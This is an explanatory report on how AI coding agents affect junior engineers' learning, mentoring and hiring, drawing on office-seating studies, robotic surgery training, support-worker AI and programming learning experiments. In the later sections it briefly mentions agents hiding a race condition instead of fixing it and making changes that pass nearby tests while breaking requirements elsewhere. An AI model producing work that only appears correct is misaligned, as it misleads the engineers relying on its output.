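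Senior engineers got less of their own work done when their teams sat together. Before the offices closed, seniors on these teams made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the firm's main code than seniors on split teams. Engineers at the firm typically made about two. The gap disappeared after the closure and returned when people came back to the office three days a week. Engineers on teams in one place then made 11.7% fewer changes overall, with the drop concentrated among experienced engineers. Mentoring probably explains much of the difference, since seniors write most of the feedback, though open-plan offices can also slow people down in other ways.

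The firm also shifted its hiring toward experienced engineers when teaching became harder. Over half of its new engineers were under 29 when the offices were open, compared with fewer than a third during the closure. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that other employers made a similar shift. They estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, but advise caution about the figure.

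The study provides little direct evidence about AI because its review data end before coding agents existed. But AI can also reduce human feedback. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell by nearly half. The study used a different measure of feedback, but a fall that large is a reason to expect some loss of learning.

### Surgeons who no longer needed a second pair of hands

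Surgery went through a similar change earlier. In a traditional open operation, the senior surgeon needs a resident (a qualified doctor training as a surgeon) to assist. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient and controls four mechanical arms alone. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, observed hundreds of robotic and traditional operations at five hospitals over two years, and interviewed surgeons and residents at another 13. Beane (2018) reports in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* that residents in robotic operations either held a suction tool at the bedside or watched from a second console and waited for a turn.

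Beane (2024), in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, follows one resident through open and robotic prostate surgery. In the open operation, she led for much of two hours, with the senior surgeon's hands beside hers. In the robotic one, she would have been lucky to operate for 15 minutes out of four hours. The senior surgeon wanted to teach, but a trainee takes longer and makes more mistakes, so the patient spends more time under anaesthetic and loses more blood, and the robot made it easy to operate without a trainee's help. Beane put the overall loss at "ten to twenty times less practice" in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020).

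Watching was a poor substitute for operating. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* explains that residents see the robot's arms move but not the surgeon's hands and feet at the controls, whose movements they have to learn to copy. When residents got a turn, seniors corrected them constantly in front of the whole room and often took back control.

A minority of trainees became good at robotic surgery anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotics during medical school and got less general training, spent long hours on simulators and YouTube videos, or operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Senior surgeons then gave them more time at the console, which left less for the other trainees. All the trainees finished with the legal right to operate with the robot.

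Beane's method is better at showing how learning broke down than how often it did. The estimate of lost practice comes from an interview, and the study did not track patients' outcomes. Still, the case closely resembles software in the ways that matter most, because an expert with a new tool can work without the novice, and involving the novice hinders the current work.

Practice is much less risky in software than in surgery, because a junior engineer can break a copy of the system without hurting anyone, while a surgeon cannot undo a cut. But hospitals went on training residents, whereas a software firm can simply stop hiring juniors. The surgical robot also still depended on the surgeon's hands. A coding agent does the work itself, so a junior needs to see how a senior instructs the agent and decides whether to believe it. Much of that now happens in writing. Russinovich and Hanselman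 describe a Microsoft project called Aspire in which seniors discuss the design with an agent in long pull requests that any colleague could read. A junior reading them would see what the senior asked for, though not always what made the senior suspicious.

Surgical training has slowly adapted. Residents in the robotic surgery curriculum at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025) are expected to practise on simulators whenever possible so that they are ready for their turn at the console.

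### AI as a carrier of expertise

The main reason to doubt this is that AI may be able to teach novices what experts know. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found good evidence of this in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study of 5,172 customer support workers at a business software company. In 2020 and 2021, the company gave some of them a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that read each customer chat and suggested replies and technical documents. The developers had trained it on the company's own chats and marked which ones came from top performers, so it learned habits that the best workers had never written down as rules, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis.

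Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%, and those with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled workers hardly got faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Managers coaching workers could review only a few conversations a week and often just told people to be quicker, whereas the tool offered specific advice during every chat without taking up experts' time.

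To test whether workers had learned from the tool or only relied on it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at software failures that cut off its suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. During these failures, people who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement came from workers who had followed the suggestions closely, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster. Most productivity studies measure people only while they have the tool, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats this study as an exception.

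The result is encouraging but imprecise. Failures were rare and not random, and the estimated time saving was larger during them (15% to 25%) than when the tool worked (10% to 15%), probably because the chats were of a different kind. The study also measured how long chats lasted, which does not show whether people solved the problems as well. A large randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba suggests caution on that point. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an AI assistant made support workers faster and raised customers' ratings, with the biggest gains for weaker workers, but did not significantly change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. The top fifth of workers got worse on both ratings and repeat contacts.

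Whether such a tool could pass on a software team's private knowledge depends on how often that knowledge appears in the records. The support tool learned things specific to one company because thousands of customers had asked about the same payroll screens. It saved about 10% of the time on the most common problems, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest, where it had fewer examples to learn from. The reason for the odd rounding in the billing system may have come up only once, in a conversation eight years ago, and training can't recover it if nobody wrote it down.

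An AI tool that can search a software team's review comments, chat channels and descriptions of changes will sometimes find an answer faster than a colleague could, but how much engineers write in those places depends partly on human contact. Emanuel and colleagues found that engineers who lost the chance to talk in person also wrote fewer comments online, and that those on teams that sat together asked 48% more follow-up questions in reviews while the offices were open. If a firm's engineers stopped explaining things to each other, its AI tools would have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a similar worry about support work, where the best workers increasingly followed the AI tool's suggestions. If those workers contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the tool may handle new problems worse.

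The support workers also still answered every customer themselves. A junior who hands a whole ticket to an AI agent does much less of the work, and the effect of that on skill has to be determined from the experiments on learning with AI.

### Preceptors and other repairs

Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, offer the most developed proposal for preserving apprenticeship in software. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes their article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*. They argue that agents give seniors an "AI boost" but impose an "AI drag" on beginners, who cannot yet steer the tools or check the results, so firms have an incentive to hire seniors and automate juniors' work. They propose that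 firms hire juniors anyway, accept that juniors reduce output at first, and make their growth an explicit goal.

Russinovich and Hanselman's scheme borrows the idea of a preceptor from nursing, where an experienced nurse supervises a new one on the ward. A trained group of senior engineers would each take three to five juniors on a real product team for at least a year. Traditional teams often have about ten juniors per technical lead. Juniors would prompt, debug and review alongside their preceptor, ask why the agent's output fails, and have a practically unlimited AI budget. Coding assistants would have a beginner mode that asks questions and lets juniors attempt a solution before it writes any code. Preceptors could read juniors' conversations with the assistant to see where they are going wrong.

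If each junior takes four hours of a preceptor's week, as assumed earlier for an ordinary junior, three to five juniors would take 12 to 20 hours, or 30% to 50% of a 40-hour week. Closer teaching would take more. The seniors' lost output at the online retailer suggests that firms should expect mentors to get less of their own work done and plan for it, instead of hoping they will fit the teaching in around it.

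Russinovich and Hanselman report no results, so the scheme remains a design. Its premise that coding agents create drag when juniors use them is also open to question, because juniors gained more than mid-level engineers in Microsoft's own rollout of the agents. However, that result leaves out the time seniors spend checking work, which is where the drag would fall.

Reading juniors' chat logs would show a preceptor which ideas they have misunderstood, but it could also backfire. A junior who knows that a supervisor will read every question may ask fewer, or ask them on a private account. The surgical residents learned badly under constant public correction, and the engineers at the retailer asked more questions when they felt comfortable with the people around them.

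Beane suggests using AI to teach trainees when they struggle and to show mentors when and how to step in. Simulator practice is easy to adapt to software, since a team can keep a copy of its system as it was before an old failure and let juniors find the fault without an agent. They could then check their answer against the real repair and the discussion around it.

Seating is the only remedy whose effects have been measured. A firm can have a junior's whole team work in the same building on the same days, and the retailer's experience suggests that having the whole team together matters. Under the three-day rule, engineers on teams based in one city worked near only 27% of their teammates on a typical day, mainly because they came in on 41% of weekdays.

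## Whether engineers learn when AI does the work

A junior engineer who hands a ticket to an AI agent can deliver working code without learning anything. Experiments have found that using AI can improve learning, reduce it or make no difference, depending largely on whether people had the AI produce an answer or explain one. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two or took place in classrooms, so they give little direct evidence about learning over a career.

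### Performance, skill formation and skill loss

Performance is what people can produce with their tools. Skill formation is an increase in what they can do unaided that comes from doing the work, and skill loss is a decline in an ability they already had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on older research showing that performance can improve without learning, and that learning can occur without improved performance. Practice that feels hard because learners have to recall things and find their own mistakes often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. An AI assistant that removes this difficulty may therefore reduce how much they learn.

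The invented scores below show how a single test can hide the difference.

| Engineer | Unaided at the start | With the agent after six months | Unaided after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior using an agent | 40 | 90 | 45 |
| Junior working by hand | 40 | not tested | 60 |
| Senior using an agent | 80 | 90 | 70 |

The junior and the senior both score 90 with the agent, so a manager who sees only finished work can't tell them apart. The senior's unaided score has fallen by 10 points, while the junior's has risen by 5, which is 15 points less than the gain of the junior who worked by hand. A single unaided test after six months would show the senior well ahead but would not reveal the senior's decline.

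People's scores with AI can also misrepresent how well they work alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who asked for AI help did worse alone afterwards than expected from their assisted scores, while those who never asked did better than expected from their earlier scores.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the best-known experiment on programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, as part of a research programme at Anthropic. They paid 52 people $150 each to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. All the participants wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio.

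After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. The instructions were to work as fast as possible. Participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering Trio's main ideas, reading code and finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to correct with an AI query or a web search.

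People with AI scored about 50% on the quiz, and people without it scored about 67%. The reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is slightly smaller, at about 15 percentage points. The published effect size implies a 95% range of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the experiment is good evidence of a loss but doesn't measure its size precisely. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone with AI finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not.

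The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to wait for a function's result. People who fixed those errors without AI had to work out ideas that the quiz later tested. Shen and Tamkin think this explains much of the difference in scores, though they did not test the explanation separately.

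They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative debugging | Had the AI check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
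| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about ideas and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI, so half of the AI users seem to have lost nothing. The people who only asked about ideas were also nearly as quick as those who delegated everything. But the groups are tiny. People also chose their own patterns, so those who asked about ideas may have been more able or more curious and might have scored well with any tool.

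### Beginners and agents

Shen and Tamkin did not test junior developers or coding agents in this experiment, though accounts of it often present it as evidence about both. Of their 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, which suggests that the loss in learning affects anyone learning something new. Four beginners are too few to show whether the loss is greater for them.

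Shen and Tamkin's tool was a chat assistant that only answered questions. They expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this prediction by asking 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

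The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it. Next, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the restricted chatbot to help. Agent users had built the original game faster and more accurately, but their understanding of it was more than 0.8 standard deviations worse. They did slightly better at adding features, because the agent had left them better code to build on. Among students whose first versions were equally good, agent users did worse at this.

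Using the agent also made differences in ability harder to see. In the chatbot group, students who already knew more about web programming built better games. In the agent group, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the game but still strongly predicted how well students understood it. A manager who judged juniors only by their finished tickets would also struggle to tell who understood the work.

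How students used the agent was related to what they understood. Those who pasted the task's own wording into their prompts got 65% of the questions right, while those who described the code they wanted got 74%, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78%, against 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next prompt. The students who approved changes file by file had known more to begin with, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. This is a warning for firms that expect juniors to learn by reviewing an agent's code. Still, the experiment measured understanding of one small program, not whether the skill transfers to the next one.

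### Exams with and without AI

Classroom studies last longer and involve beginners. Maier and colleagues also combined ten studies, with 1,069 programming students, that compared exam scores after teaching with and without AI. Overall, students taught with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47.

That average combines two very different results. When students could use AI in the exam, those taught with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher, enough for the average student to beat about 78% of those taught without it. When the exam was unaided, the effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The students therefore showed no detectable gain in skill on average, though the interval includes a moderate loss or a modest gain. Seven of the ten studies lasted less than ten weeks, and six did not assign students to AI at random.

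Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether people also forget faster after working with AI. They gave 55 undergraduates three short problems in C to solve with either ChatGPT or Google search without AI features. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the search group 69%. On a quiz about the problems immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

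The gap barely changed, so the ChatGPT group had learned less during the session rather than forgetting more afterward. Two days later, 41% of them could not recall any of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the search group. But the quiz partly tested memory of those programs, and engineers may not need to remember them. The ChatGPT group also spent about 16 minutes on the problems while the search group spent 24, so less practice may explain part of the difference.

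Fan summarises a trial with a similar result after a longer delay. Barcaui had 120 students study either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods, and the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

### AI as a tutor

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use AI, mostly ChatGPT. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students without AI got 56.3% of the answers right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

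Some of the immediate gain came from cheating. Students with access to AI broke the rules of the first test more often, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller gain is more trustworthy.

The results may differ from Shen and Tamkin's because the participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and test scores earned them lottery tickets. Most students used the full 35 minutes with or without AI, and those with AI spent more of that time reading and less writing. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and asked them to work quickly. A junior engineer with a queue of assigned tasks is in a position much more like that of Shen and Tamkin's participants.

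How students used AI mattered here too. About 61% of the AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% had it do the work for them. Graders rated the second group's first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When everyone wrote an unaided essay a week later, that advantage was gone. The 9% was only a handful of students, and they had again chosen for themselves how to use AI.

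Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use avoid that problem. The largest is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, which Fan and *The Capability Transfer* (2026) both describe. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A second version of the tutor gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Students with that version did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about as well on the exam.

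Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments, including that one, in which researchers randomly guided some users of the same AI tool. Guidance raised later test scores in four of them:

| How researchers guided use | Gain in later test scores, standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Hints instead of solutions (Bastani and colleagues) | 0.18 |
| Written guidance (Gallegos) | 0.22 |
| A structured sequence of prompts (Hou and colleagues) | 0.78 |
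| Required note-taking (Kreijkes and colleagues) | 0.13 to 0.14 |

In the other two studies, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than ChatGPT, and written advice led students to paste questions less often but did not raise their exam scores. All six compare guided with unguided use, so a gain in the table may not mean that students learned more than they would have without AI.

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of lesson that taught first-year students in Canada to write prompts asking for explanations and hints. The lessons ranged from a two-sentence reminder to an exercise with automated feedback, and the analysis covered the 431 students who completed every stage. Prompting improved by 8 to 51 percentage points, depending on the lesson, and the improvement lasted six weeks. Final exam scores did not differ between the groups,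 which suggests that students can learn to ask good questions without learning noticeably more programming.

*AI Cosmos* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University, compared three AI systems for practising competitive programming. On new problems a week later, students who had used an unrestricted assistant averaged 61.5 out of 100, while those who had used a tutor that withheld complete solutions averaged 49.8. Students whose tutor also withheld solutions but let them write, run and repair code alongside it averaged 68.0. Only 54 of the 140 recruits finished, and the overall differences could be due to chance. If the order is real, withholding solutions helps only when learners have a good way to find them themselves.

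### Skills people already had

Experienced engineers face a different risk, because they can lose skills they stop practising. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *The Capability Transfer* describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors performed worse in the three months after its introduction than in the three months before.

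*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that such a comparison can show a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of patients or wider trends. For instance, doctors may pay less attention on days when the AI is off. The research on coding tools discussed here includes no comparable study of engineers' unaided skill.

Using AI can also make experienced people better at working without it. Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* registered a trial in which lawyers at several levels of expertise use a tool that drafts and critiques patent claims. Contractor and Reyes report that, in a 2026 paper by Autor and colleagues, an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not juniors'. This is likely because seniors can tell which of the AI's suggestions are worth remembering.

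Novices can still learn when they use AI, however. In an experiment Daniel Schwarcz describes in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who used AI early in a piece of legal analysis did better later without it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much legal work, and that the effects of relying on AI for years are unknown.

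### From one hour to two years

Shen and Tamkin's experiment gave participants an hour with a new library, so it may overstate how much learning engineers lose over a career. The participants had no reason to remember Trio, while an engineer who uses it every day will run into the missed ideas again. Juniors can also ask colleagues for help, which the participants could not do.

A junior who learns less per ticket with AI may also make up for it by finishing more tickets. If AI multiplies the number of tickets by *m* and preserves a share *s* of the learning in each, total learning is multiplied by *s* × *m*. At the company with the doubling target, AI raised the output of engineers below senior level by 27%. A junior there would learn at least as much overall if each ticket taught at least 1/1.27, or 79%, as much as before. If AI doubled output, 50% would be enough. This calculation overstates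 learning with AI because it assumes that the twentieth similar ticket teaches as much as the first.

The loss could also grow over time. An engineer who rarely debugs alone gets little practice and may then need AI for the next bug. Competitive programming offers limited evidence of this, since contest ratings track ability over long periods. According to Fan, Yao found that programmers whose practice showed signs of heavy reliance on AI improved less if they used it to replace their own work, but not if they used it to complement that work. This is a correlation, and programmers who were losing interest may have both practised less and delegated more.

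The longer workplace studies published in 2026 do not settle whether engineers learn when AI does the work, because they did not test how well engineers work without it. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers. Those who used AI wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. The extra deletions could mean that developers were carefully rejecting bad suggestions or accepting code without understanding it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers and found a modest shift of attention towards checking, but it relied on the engineers' own perceptions.

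A two-year study of new hires would have to test each person before they got the tools. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes a suitable design for workplaces in general: measure expertise at the start, introduce the AI in a random order, track how much people rely on it, and test them without it at intervals. The tests could ask junior engineers to find an old fault in a saved copy of the company's system, or to review an agent's pull request that contains planted mistakes. Another test could use a system the junior has never seen, to check whether the skill transfers. The researchers should also test people who leave, because other employers may be hiring away the juniors who learned most.

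Such a study would have to be large. With a conventional 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. An effect as big as Shen and Tamkin's 0.74 needs 29 people per group, but an effect of 0.3 needs 174. Randomising whole teams with four juniors each, whose scores are mildly correlated (0.1), raises that to about 227. If researchers could not trace a quarter of them after two years, the study would need to start with roughly 600 juniors across both groups, more than even the company with 802 developers employs.

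Few firms would agree to keep half of their juniors off AI for two years, and the juniors might not comply. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were not allowed AI used it anyway. A more realistic trial would give everyone AI and vary how they use it. For example, half could hand tickets straight to an agent, while the other half had to write down a diagnosis or attempt a fix first. Fan proposes experiments of this kind, which would vary whether the AI supplies answers, hints or feedback on the learner's own attempt. They would not show how much less juniors learn with AI than by working by hand, but firms choosing how to use agents have more need to compare ways of using them.

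### Which skills engineers will still need

Losing a skill matters only if the skill is still useful. Remembering the name of a Trio command matters little when an agent can supply it. Understanding what happens when two parts of a program run at once matters more, because an engineer who doesn't understand this may not notice that an agent has hidden a race condition instead of fixing it. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging, which engineers need when they check an agent's code, though their quiz covered only one library.

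Working with agents may also teach skills that tests taken without AI miss. A junior who directs an agent all day practises describing problems, dividing them up and judging results, which few juniors did much of before. A fair test would include work both with and without the agent. The students whom Xiao and colleagues taught became better at prompting, which could be useful at work even though it did not raise their exam scores.

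A stronger objection is that engineers have safely given up skills before. Compilers took over writing machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, and most engineers could not write or check it themselves. If agents become as dependable as compilers, engineers might safely give up debugging by hand too. Agents already do some of the checking, as the spread of automated code review shows.

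But people trust compilers because compilers follow fixed rules and very rarely make mistakes. Agents still make mistakes that tests miss. Even an agent that never made a coding error could build the wrong thing from a vague request. Noticing that takes knowledge of the software and its users. None of these experiments tested whether it also takes years of writing code by hand.

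## Whether a junior's knowledge compounds and an AI tool's does not

People who defend junior hiring often argue that a junior gets better with every ticket, as they learn the firm's systems, and an AI tool does not. If so, a firm that compares the two on this month's output undervalues the junior, even though the tool may close tickets faster. The argument depends on claims about juniors, firms and AI tools, some of which are better supported than others.

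### Compounding and accumulation

Knowledge accumulates when a person learns more each year. It compounds when what they learn also makes later learning faster, and when they pass it on so that newcomers start further ahead. Memorising the names of fifty internal tools only accumulates knowledge, because the fifty-first name will take as long to learn as the first. An engineer who understands how the firm stores customer records will learn the billing system sooner, because it uses the same records, and can then explain both to a new colleague in an afternoon.

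Suppose two engineers each learn 10 units in their first year. If one keeps learning 10 units a year and the other learns 20% more each year than the year before, their totals after five years are 50 and 74. After two years the totals are only 20 and 22, so compounding matters most for people who stay a long time.

A junior's learning can also slow down. In *There Has Never Been a Better Time to be a Junior Developer*, the developer Aaron Stannard complains that droves of "senior" developers have spent 10 to 15 years in a role without getting far beyond what they learned in the first one to five. He gives no figures, but his complaint is a fair reason not to assume that a promising junior will still be learning quickly in year ten.

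### The argument for hiring juniors

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Juniors improve by working on the firm's own systems.
2. The firm keeps what they gain.
3. An AI tool does not learn from doing the same work.
4. The tool improves when its vendor releases a better version, which the firm's competitors can buy too.

If all this is true, giving a ticket to a junior instead of an agent leaves the firm with knowledge its rivals cannot buy, in addition to the finished code.

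Defenders of junior hiring tend to stress what people learn and its future value. Russinovich and Hanselman write that simple bug fixes teach juniors a project's coding standards, its architecture and the systems that build and test it. Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, said in an interview that business results are what employees did yesterday, but "your skills are what you'll do for me tomorrow" (Knight, 2026, *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy*).

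In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Wolfgang Rohde (2026) describes how a firm could lose this knowledge without noticing. Managers see plausible AI output and conclude that AI has replaced the skill needed to produce it. They hire less and depend more on outside platforms, and fewer people learn how the systems work. Rohde calls the result "capability debt", by analogy with technical debt, the shortcuts in code that engineers have to repair later. The paper has no new data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

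On the other side, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, told investors in May that engineering numbers had stayed flat because AI made the existing engineers more efficient, and that the new coding agents had shown "even more dramatic capabilities", according to Burleigh (2026), in *As AI slashes white-collar jobs*. Those efficiency gains don't show what juniors would have become. A reader commenting on Miao's *Junior Developers in the Age of AI* suspected that some firms hope AI will also replace seniors before their current ones leave. If that happens, a junior's future skill will be worth much less, however fast it grows.

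Stannard, who fits neither camp, thinks AI threatens "expensive, slow senior developers who refuse to adapt" more than juniors, because a junior can use it as a mentor and catch up. That is a reason to hire juniors, but it also implies that long experience is worth less than experienced developers think.

### Whether juniors keep improving

There is good evidence that juniors can improve by working on a firm's systems. At the online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, engineers who had sat with their teammates wrote better code long afterwards. But that improvement came from doing the work and getting feedback on it, and a junior who hands whole tickets to an agent may get much less of either.

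Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, thinks AI can speed up a junior's learning. In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, he puts the time before a junior becomes worth more than they cost at 24 months traditionally and 9 months with AI. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he explains that AI narrows the search. A junior who might once have spent three hours choosing a library can now choose from AI's suggestions in twenty minutes and spend the rest of the time learning.

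Miao's interviews offer some support. Arjun Kannan, the chief technology officer of Residesk, says that "our top juniors are now getting up to speed in 3 months" because they learn the basics on their own. But these are the company's best juniors, and neither Beck nor Kannan compares juniors who use AI with similar people who worked without it.

Beck's claim is consistent with the experiments on learning, in which people who asked AI for explanations did far better than people who had it write everything. Beck likewise says the bet succeeds only if managers reward learning over production and teach juniors not to accept whatever the AI produces. A firm that sets a target for merged pull requests encourages its juniors to put production ahead of learning.

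Matt Beane, who studied the surgical trainees, now runs SkillBench, a company that helps firms decide which work to protect. It breaks a team's work into small tasks and scores each one on how much AI speeds it up and how much skill a person gains by doing it, according to IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*. Firms can then automate what Beane calls "skill deserts", where people learn little. Renaming a variable in 200 files would be one. Tracing a payment that fails twice a day would score high on both measures, so a firm using this approach would leave some of that work to juniors even though an agent might be quicker.

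### What the firm keeps when a junior leaves

A firm benefits from what a junior learns only while the junior stays. Beck assumes that 20% leave each year, which he considers low for technology companies. If juniors take 24 months to become worth more than they cost, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% are still there at that point, and the firm's investment in the other 36% never pays off. If they take 9 months, about 85% (0.8^0.75) are still there and only 15% are lost. Faster learning therefore shortens the firm's wait for a return and means that more juniors stay long enough to provide one.

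Good training can also make engineers easier to lose, since other employers value general skill just as much. When an engineer leaves, the firm keeps their tests, their documentation and what they explained to colleagues, and a newcomer they trained may train somebody else. A firm with only one junior and nobody for them to teach loses nearly all of that junior's knowledge when they leave.

Unlike a junior's knowledge, an agent's instructions stay with the firm when an engineer resigns, and the firm can copy them to every engineer's computer in seconds. But it is unclear how much knowledge they contain.

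### What an agent keeps from its work

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Closing a customer's ticket usually does not change them, so the model is the same on Tuesday as it was on Monday. In this sense, it is true that AI tools do not learn from a firm's work.

Text does carry over from one session to the next. An agent can read the code, the tests and the history of past changes. Many teams also keep a file of project instructions for it, and some tools have a memory feature that lets the agent write notes and look them up later. If an agent cleans up odd-looking rounding in the billing system and a customer complains, a developer can add a line to the file saying not to change the rounding without asking the finance team. Every later session on that project then starts with that line in its context. A junior who made the same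 mistake would remember it too, but would have to tell colleagues one by one.

An agent's knowledge of a firm can accumulate, but it is harder to say whether it compounds. After the complaint, a junior may realise that customers' software can depend on small details of what the firm sends out, and take more care with the tax reports next month. The line in the agent's file covers only rounding. An agent might write down the broader lesson if asked, but it would also have to find the note at the right moment and see that it applied. Somebody also has to delete the line once the customer has bought new software.

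Adding notes can also make them harder to use. Rohde cites research in which language models did worse when the information they needed was in a less prominent part of a long text. He also warns of changes that satisfy the immediate request and pass the nearby tests but violate a requirement elsewhere in the system, such as compatibility with older versions. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since, so it doesn't show how large these problems are now.

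Written instructions can still be very effective. A Salesforce team had to move 33 API endpoints, the points where other programs request data or actions, to a new architecture. Engineers wrote a set of rules and some finished examples, then let Claude Code repeatedly build, test and fix the rest. The team had estimated 231 days of work and finished in 13, with fewer incidents than a traditional effort, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026).

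That is an 18-fold speedup against an estimate, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the rules. The case was also favourable because the 33 jobs were similar and each could be checked with tests. The engineers who wrote the rules had to understand both the old system and the new one, and much of what they wrote was no longer useful after the move. The case supports the idea that one person's knowledge, once written down, can guide a lot of work. It is weaker evidence on whether an agent could have acquired that knowledge itself.

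Firms can go further and train a model on their own records, as the customer support company did in 2020 and 2021. This changes the model's weights, so the tool does learn from the firm's work, though it learns less about rare problems.

A fair test of agent memory would use a company's real tickets. One agent would have a year of notes on the code, and an identical agent would have none. An engineer with a year's experience of the system and an equally skilled newcomer would each direct an agent without notes on the same tickets. If the notes closed most of the gap between the newcomer and the experienced engineer, they would serve much the same purpose as a junior's growing knowledge. Researchers would have to repeat the test after a second year, because the engineer's lead should widen if the engineer's knowledge compounds and the notes merely accumulate.

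### Improvements that every firm can buy

Vendors release a new model to all subscribers at about the same time, so a firm can hardly gain a lasting lead by subscribing, though it can still benefit from the improvement. METR reported in November that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, they would grow about a hundredfold during Beck's traditional 24-month ramp, and no junior improves that fast.

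The comparison is uneven because METR's tasks need little knowledge of a particular firm, while much of what a junior learns in two years is about their firm. Better models may reduce the junior's advantage by working out more of a firm's history from its code, tickets and chat records, but they cannot work out what nobody recorded.

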